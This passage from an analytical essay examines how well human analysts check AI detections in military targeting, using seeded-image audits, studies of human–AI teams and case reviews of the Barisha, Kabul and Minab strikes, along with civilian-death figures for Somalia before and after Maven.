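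Good scores on test images don't show that the whole process works. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried banned items through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, even though screeners had worked with fictional threat images for years. Those attempts also tested body scanners and searches by hand. A targeting staff could run a similar test in an exercise by following a known false detection from the first click to the commander's desk to see who stops it.

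### An audit of the check

Suppose a supervisor adds 40 known false detections and ten known threats to the busy queue each day. After five days, the analysts have seen 200 known false detections and accepted 30, or 15 per cent. Allowing for chance, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 11 to 21 per cent. Even the lower end is more than twice the 5 per cent used in the earlier calculations.

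If the analysts accept 15 per cent of false alarms, they pass 150 of the 1,000 along with 17 real threats. Precision after one check is then about 10 per cent (8 to 14 per cent across the interval) instead of 25. Two independent checks of this quality give a precision of 42 per cent instead of 87, and three give 82 per cent instead of 99. A commander who relied on the old figure for three checks would expect one wrong target in a hundred and get about one in five or six.

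The result describes the team as a whole, not each analyst. Each of the three analysts saw only about 67 of the false detections, and someone who accepted ten of them could have a true acceptance rate anywhere between 8 and 25 per cent. The supervisor needs several weeks of tests to judge one person. Punishing people for a bad score would also be unwise, because they can avoid accepting any false detection by rejecting everything. The supervisor would be able to detect this because they would also reject the known threats.

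Many organisations instead count how often people agree with the software, because the computer records it automatically. But the agreement rate alone doesn't show whether an analyst can tell real threats from false alarms. In the main example, a careful analyst accepts 67 of the 1,018 detections, or 6.6 per cent, and keeps 17 real threats. Someone who picked 67 at random would have the same agreement rate but keep only about one. A high agreement rate is no more informative. If 95 per cent of detections are real, as they might be in a large tank battle, an analyst who agrees with 95 per cent may have found every false alarm or may have just rejected every twentieth picture.

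Agreement between two analysts has the same weakness. Two analysts who reject every detection always agree, and at the lower threshold they are correct on 98 per cent of detections.

### Results that should reduce the system's permissions

A bad audit result usually leads to more training, but during that training the software keeps sending detections to analysts who can't check them properly. A force should therefore reduce the permissions as soon as it gets the result and restore them after a successful retest. The limits below fit the main example, and a force should set its own before the first test.

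| Audit result | Change to the system's permissions |
|---|---|
| Analysts accept 17 or more of 200 known false detections | Nobody may nominate a target from this queue |
| Analysts reject six or more of 50 known threats | An empty queue no longer counts as evidence that an area is clear |
| Detections wait longer than a finding stays valid | The software sends fewer alerts until the queue clears |
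| Labels turn more right answers wrong than wrong answers right | The software hides its labels until the analyst has answered |
| Analysts accept detections faster than anyone could open the required records | The software returns the files and blocks any nomination based on them |
| Unaided scores fall clearly below the previous test | The software may no longer be the only search of the area |

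At 17 of 200, the whole 95 per cent interval lies above 5 per cent, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. Only a result of three or fewer would put the whole interval below 5 per cent, and anything from four to 16 is inconclusive. An inconclusive result is good enough for sending a drone. For nominating targets, the force should keep testing until the result is conclusive, because a wrong guess could harm the people near the target.

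The time limit can identify reviews that were too short, but it can't confirm that longer ones were careful. Four seconds isn't long enough to search a list of protected sites, but an analyst who had a file open for ten minutes may have been away from the desk.

### Does human oversight help at all?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people can't provide the oversight most of them require. On his reading of the research, people are poor at telling when an algorithm is wrong, so having them oversee it gives a false sense of security. Their presence also lets agencies use faulty software and blame the person overseeing it when something goes wrong.

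The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations. When people alone beat the AI, adding the AI improved the result by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI alone beat people, adding people made it worse by 0.54.

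In the main example, neither the analyst nor the detector could do the job alone. An analyst would need nearly 1,700 hours to spend a minute on each of the 100,000 objects, and 98 of every 100 alarms the detector raises are false. The analyst's check removes 950 false alarms and misses about one real threat. The careless analysts in the audit still remove 850 false alarms.

The objection becomes much stronger as detectors improve. If 990 of 1,000 detections in the open desert are real, an analyst who meets the usual assumptions removes 9.5 of the ten false ones but also rejects 49.5 real ones. The check is then worthwhile only if C, the harm of acting on a false threat, is more than about five times B, the benefit of acting on a real one. Over open water, where C may be small, the analyst probably does more harm than good, but in a town, where C might be 50 times B, the check is still clearly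 worth having.

People also help more when they bring information that the software lacks. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave radiologists AI predictions that were more accurate than most of the radiologists were. This did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. Giving them the patient's history did improve it. As detectors improve, analysts will therefore add less by re-examining the same images, but they can still correct a detector that recognises every truck perfectly if they find out what a warehouse is used for.

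Newer work suggests that dividing up the cases can succeed where joint judgement disappoints. In one group of a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, AI software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious places. Hernström and colleagues (2025) report that radiologists in this group found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the group where two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. They did so with 44 per cent less reading and about the same share of false alarms. The trial shows that a well-designed combination can beat the previous human system under real working conditions, but it doesn't contradict Vaccaro's result, because it had no group in which AI worked alone.

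The law places the duty to verify on people, but a person can be legally responsible for a check that catches nothing. Keeping a person in charge of a strike because of that duty, regardless of the averages, therefore comes close to the practice Green criticises. An Israeli intelligence officer, quoted second-hand in The Conversation, said that having a human review every AI-generated target in Gaza was "not feasible at all". If so, the army had a legal reason to strike fewer targets, even if an officer had signed off on each one.

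Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that the use is appropriate and that its form of oversight works, and that people outside the agency should be able to review the evidence. An audit with seeded images could supply part of that evidence for aerial detection. The audit would be more convincing if someone outside the unit chose the images and received the results at the same time as the commander, because a commander who wants more targets has little reason to look for a failed check.

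## Three air strikes that killed civilians, examined step by step

Tests with images show how well analysts check detections under conditions chosen by a supervisor, while investigators of real strikes work back from the deaths to the check that might have prevented them. Software played a different part in each of the three American strikes below. In Barisha, a detector reportedly found the vehicle that helicopters then attacked. In Kabul, people seem to have chosen the target without software. In Minab, the target came from an old database, and staff used Maven to help turn such entries into a list of targets for the first day of a war.

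### Barisha, Syria, 2019

One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, three farm workers were driving home from an olive press. According to Shabibi, most American surveillance was focused on the compound, and Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack, and helicopters hit the workers' vehicle, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third man, Barakat, lost his right arm and some use of his left hand.

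This account combines two sources. Barakat described the attack to the broadcaster NPR in 2019. Maven's part became public only in 2026, in Manson's book, and no published official document confirms it.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. According to NPR, the military said it treated the vehicle as hostile because the vehicle had approached its forces and not stopped after warning shots. Barakat remembered no warning, only that helicopters arrived and "Suddenly, we were hit." Both accounts could be sincere, because people in a moving car at night may not realise that gunfire is meant as a warning to them. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

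If the military's account is right, the decisive evidence was probably that the men kept driving. That may have been weak evidence. If, for example, 90 per cent of fighters would drive on after warning shots in the dark, and so would 60 per cent of farm workers who didn't understand what was happening, driving on would multiply the odds of a threat by only 1.5.

Public sources do not show what checks came between Maven's detection and the commander's order. An analyst may have studied the vehicle for several minutes, or the detection may have gone straight to the commander. They also do not show what class and score the software gave the vehicle, or whether anyone thought they saw weapons.

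The detection seems to have been correct, since there was a vehicle on the road. The dispute is over whether it was a threat, which a detector trained on appearance can't determine. But if Manson's account is right, the soldiers might never have noticed the three men without Maven. A detector that finds more vehicles gives people more chances to protect their own side or misjudge a stranger. A force that installs one during a raid therefore also needs more capacity to check detections.

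### Kabul, Afghanistan, 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a Hellfire missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard in Kabul. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the city's airport had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans, and commanders expected another attack.

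Lieutenant General Sami Said, then the inspector general of the US Air Force, led the official review. His report is secret, but he briefed reporters on it in November 2021. Staff had intelligence that Islamic State's Afghan branch would use a white Corolla. They followed one for about eight hours and interpreted the driver's stops and the handover of a bag as preparations for a bombing. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation and had been carrying containers of water.

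Said blamed mistakes in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to see new evidence as support for what one already believes. He found no violation of the law of war. The video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought a person watching live could easily miss the child.

White Corollas are common in Kabul, so the description alone was weak evidence. Suppose 1,000 of them were on the roads and one belonged to the bomber. If each suspicious stop were twice as likely for the bomber as for an ordinary driver, it would take ten stops to bring the chance up to about half, and sixteen to pass the 98 per cent bar for a strike that could kill a family. Even that assumes each stop was separate evidence. Once the staff believed they were watching a bomber, each new stop looked suspicious partly because of the earlier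 ones. (The real starting odds were better than one in a thousand if the staff first saw the car near a place already under suspicion.)

Eight hours of surveillance did not protect the family because nobody was assigned to argue that the driver was innocent. Said recommended measures against confirmation bias, better sharing of information, and a review of how staff check for civilians before a strike. He also suggested a "red team" to challenge the main view, much as the second analyst does in the procedure above.

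Commanders also misread the evidence after the strike. They first said that a large second explosion showed the car had held a bomb, but later concluded that a gas tank had probably caused it. Officials acknowledged the mistake within weeks but did not formally punish anyone. Ahmadi's employer criticised that decision, and whether the errors amounted to negligence remains disputed.

Said's public findings do not mention Maven or any other detector. As far as outsiders can tell, people made this mistake without help from AI. Lawfare places the Kabul strike in a series of mistaken American strikes and argues that whether AI was involved is not the real problem. The strike shows that keeping software out of a decision doesn't make it safe, but it doesn't show that software would have done better. A detector trained to find people might have marked the child in time to stop the launch, while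 one trained to find cars would only have correctly marked the Corolla.

### Minab, Iran, 2026: how a school stayed on the target list

Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military leaders consider the site of the Minab strike a "deliberate target", one that planners choose in advance and not in response to a new detection. The planners believed it was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

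American and Israeli forces began their war on Iran on Saturday 28 February 2026, a school day there. AP reconstructed the morning from interviews, video and satellite images. Bombs started falling on Tehran at about 9.40, and teachers at the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab telephoned parents and asked them to collect their children. State media announced the closure of all schools at 10.15. Missiles then hit at least five buildings in the compound that the school shared with the base. Hundreds of pupils may have been at the school that morning, though some had already left with their parents.

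The building had once been part of the base. Images from 2013 showed one compound, but by 2016 there was a fence and a separate school entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which summarises a CNN report. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, a summary of a Bloomberg investigation, adds that a 2018 image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

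An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that this tool had no link to the official target database. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. Democratic senator Kaine (2026) complains in a letter to Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

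The New York Times reported that targeting officials used a satellite picture about seven years old that did not show the school. But the school's play markings were already visible in commercial images by early 2019, seven years before the strike. Either the picture was older than reported, or it was too coarse or too tightly cropped, or people looked at the school and mistook it for a barracks. Newer pictures would help if the picture was too old, but they would do little to correct a reviewer who expects to see a barracks.

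Whatever the picture's exact age, the finding needed an expiry date. Suppose a military building has a 1 per cent chance each year of changing to another use. The chance that an initially correct entry was still correct would fall to 98 per cent after two years and 93 per cent after seven. On a list of 1,000 targets with seven-year-old information, about 68 entries would be wrong. Most of those buildings wouldn't have become schools, but nobody could tell which ones had without looking again.

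### Warnings and haste

Cohen reports in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school. Common Dreams, summarising CNN's earlier report, adds that, according to the warnings, the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted".

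This is the most serious allegation about Minab, and it comes from a few anonymous sources. It is also unclear how specific the warnings were. If the platform had put the same alert on 800 of 1,000 targets, commanders would have learned very little about this building in particular, but they would have known that most of the list needed work before anyone used it.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. At 45 minutes per target, the later verification steps for 1,000 targets would take 750 hours, or about five eight-hour days for 19 analysts. New satellite pictures would add time, and some targets would need far longer, but the work is small compared with preparing for a war. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets "just isn't the same thing" as responding to an attack.

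The military also has an optional process called target vetting, in which staff check the intelligence behind a target. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official believes no commander would skip it on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether the command used this process.

### The missing civilian-harm review

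The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams help commanders confirm that targets are military, draw up no-strike lists and suggest smaller weapons (Michigan Public, 2026). Hegseth cut these teams by about 90 per cent. The Free Press Journal reports that Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one and that no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site. The rules did not require such a review.

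One person working a 40-hour week could spend 2.4 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, and a team of ten could spend 24 minutes on each. A specialist would probably have noticed a football pitch given 24 minutes and a recent picture, but might well have approved the target too given 2.4 minutes and the official database.

A former Pentagon official told AP that the bombing was a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. The cuts can't be the whole explanation, because the 2019 note went astray long before they were made. Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's civilian-protection office in 2024, also told AP that staff already knew the no-strike list was out of date. The office was updating the list when the cuts stopped the work.

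### Maven's part in Minab

According to The Free Press Journal, staff processed the site through Maven along with many others, and it became a recommended target for the first day. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that some people at Central Command trusted Maven too much and expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence.

In most of the automation-bias experiments above, people acted on the software's output. At Minab, staff seem to have taken the absence of a warning to mean the data was sound. The closest parallel is the breast-screening experiment in which experienced readers missed more cancers when the software had left them unmarked. But those readers were using software built to find cancers, whereas Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". The company also said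 there was no evidence its software caused the strike.

People familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is contractually responsible for the quality of the data, but users may never have read the contracts. An on-screen notice such as "Maven has not checked the age of this intelligence" could have corrected the misunderstanding.

Early reports mostly blamed people. Officials told the New York Times in March that AI was "unlikely" to have caused the strike, according to Gizmodo (2026). Albergotti's sources also blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. He argues that AI probably would not have made this mistake, since an internet search or a closer look at satellite images could have revealed the school. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

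He is probably right that software comparing old and new images could have marked the walls. But he also reports that reviewers would normally request such a comparison only after noticing an anomaly, and it is unclear whether anyone did. Because the comparison is optional, it is little help to a reviewer who has no reason to doubt the target.

The two explanations are compatible. People made the entry and failed to update it, and other people later relied on Maven to catch mistakes like it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can amplify failures it did not create. This fits Minab better than NDTV's headline, which attributes the strike to an AI "kill chain". But it is hard to measure how much Maven amplified the failure, because a large staff working by hand could have copied the same entry onto the same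 list. Maven's clearest contribution may have been speed, which let the staff process many more old entries in the time they had.

After the strike, Palantir reportedly added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify a target. Suppose five targets on a list of 1,000 have become civilian sites, and the new tool flags 80 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. The tool would be well worth using, because staff would receive four correct warnings and about 50 false ones, and could check them all in about 40 hours.

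The fifth site would still be on the list, and staff would now have more reason to assume that Maven had cleared it. The tool would also need information from outside the official database, because it would find no inconsistency if it read only the wrong entry and copies of it. There are no public figures on how many bad targets it catches.

### Death tolls, investigations and open disputes

The reported tolls differ. Cohen cites Iranian state media as reporting that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, 182 people in total, but AP says state media reported 168 deaths in total. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people died. Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 children and 34 adults, and puts the toll between 157 and 168. Airwars' minimum of 157 is the safest figure to use because Iran's government controlled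 most of the information from Minab and used the deaths in its propaganda.

A UN fact-finding mission reported on 17 September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had carried out an indiscriminate attack, which is a war crime. The mission concluded that American forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly, according to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. CNN's account of the bypassed warnings would support the finding, though knowing that a whole list is old is different from knowing that one building may be a school.

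Reuters also reports the mission's claim that the United States relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This is hard to reconcile with the account of an old database entry that nobody updated. Both could be true if a new tip pointed to a building already listed as military in the database, but the tip itself would still need to be explained.

The Pentagon's investigation could resolve much of this. According to lawmakers, the officer in charge submitted a first version in April. Bloomberg reported in September that the investigation had been effectively complete for months but was still unpublished, and no release appears to have followed. Press accounts of its findings therefore rely on anonymous officials. President Trump told AP's reporters and others in the summer that he had seen nothing to suggest the United States was responsible, and later said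 that nobody might ever be able to say what happened.

The military normally reviews important strikes in three stages. Cohen's sources said that analysts finished the first two within a week, but that by early July nobody had ordered the third, which is the most thorough. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two couldn't run at the same time. One of Cohen's sources disputed this. The sources also said that Central Command had restricted access to the investigators' interviews, so officers who were still choosing targets in Iran couldn't learn from them. After the Kabul strike, by contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

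### The three cases against the verification steps

The table compares what is publicly known about each strike with the eight steps for verifying a detection.

| Step | Barisha | Kabul | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Date and place | Apparently current | Current; drones watched live | Failed: the information was years old |
| 2. Unmarked image | Not public | People watched for hours but missed a child | Repeated reviews left the entry unchanged |
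| 3. Innocent explanation | Not public | Failed: staff read aid work as preparation for a bombing | The 2019 note suggested one but didn't reach the target staff |
| 4. Current use | Not public who they thought was in the vehicle | Failed: staff did not recognise a family's courtyard | Failed: the database still listed a military site |
| 5. Independent check | Not public | Weak: one expectation shaped the reading of later evidence | A separate tool held the answer, with no link to the database |
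| 6. Protected sites | Not public | Not public | Failed: target staff did not know about the school |
| 7. Attempt to refute | Not public | Missing; Said recommended a red team afterwards | No civilian-harm review; use of target vetting unclear |
| 8. Confidence and expiry | Not public | Failed: staff did not update their view when the child appeared | Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old data |

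For Barisha, seven of the eight rows give no information about a check, so public sources don't show how well staff verified the detection. In Kabul, the pictures were current but people misunderstood them, while at Minab a current picture would probably have prevented the mistake. A force that responded to Minab only by buying fresher imagery could still misread it, as happened in Kabul.

### What case reports can show

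Case reports can disprove general claims. The Kabul strike shows that long human observation doesn't guarantee a correct decision, and the Minab strike shows that a building can pass several reviews while its entry is wrong. Case reports can also suggest tests. For example, a supervisor could put a school with an old "barracks" entry on a practice target list and see whether anyone notices the error.

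These three cases are known only because civilians died and somebody investigated, so they can't show how often such failures happen. Suppose 40 per cent of strikes go ahead without a second analyst, whether or not they hit the right target. Even if the missing check made no difference, there would be a 78 per cent chance that at least one of three strikes picked at random lacked it. To learn whether a step prevents mistakes, investigators must also study strikes that went well.

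Hindsight makes the clues look clearer than they were. The 2019 note stands out now, but analysts may have recorded thousands of insignificant changes at other sites. Whether staff should have found this note depends partly on how many others they would have had to read.

Readers can also mistake repeated reporting for independent confirmation. NDTV, The Free Press Journal and Hindustan Times all summarise one Bloomberg investigation, and Common Dreams and The New Arab both summarise one CNN report, so these five articles rest on only two original investigations. The 2019 note has somewhat better support because a US official also described it to AP, though that official may have spoken to other reporters too.

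### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Counting many strikes avoids some of these problems. Maven reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi's count for Airwars lists 64 American strikes in Somalia before Maven arrived and 153 afterwards. At least 25 civilians died in the earlier strikes and at least 79 in the later ones.

Civilian deaths per strike rose by roughly a third, from about 0.39 to 0.52. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 came from the larger number of strikes and 19 from the higher rate. Just a few especially deadly attacks could account for those 19, so the rise in the rate is much less certain than the rise in the total.

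These figures don't show that Maven caused the increase. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which let commanders strike under looser rules for protecting civilians than the Obama administration had set. Strikes had already become more frequent that year. Looser rules could raise both the number of strikes and the deaths in each one, even without Maven. Maven's integration lead also told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars of the time.

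Maven could still have contributed. If its detectors helped troops find more people to attack, the software partly caused some of the additional strikes and the deaths in them. But special operators in Somalia disconnected the early version because it was wrong so often, and an unknown number of the 153 strikes may therefore have taken place without it.

Researchers could make a better comparison if they knew the dates on which the units disconnected and reconnected Maven. They could compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, then check whether the units had also changed their targets or weapons. The military presumably has those dates but has not published them.
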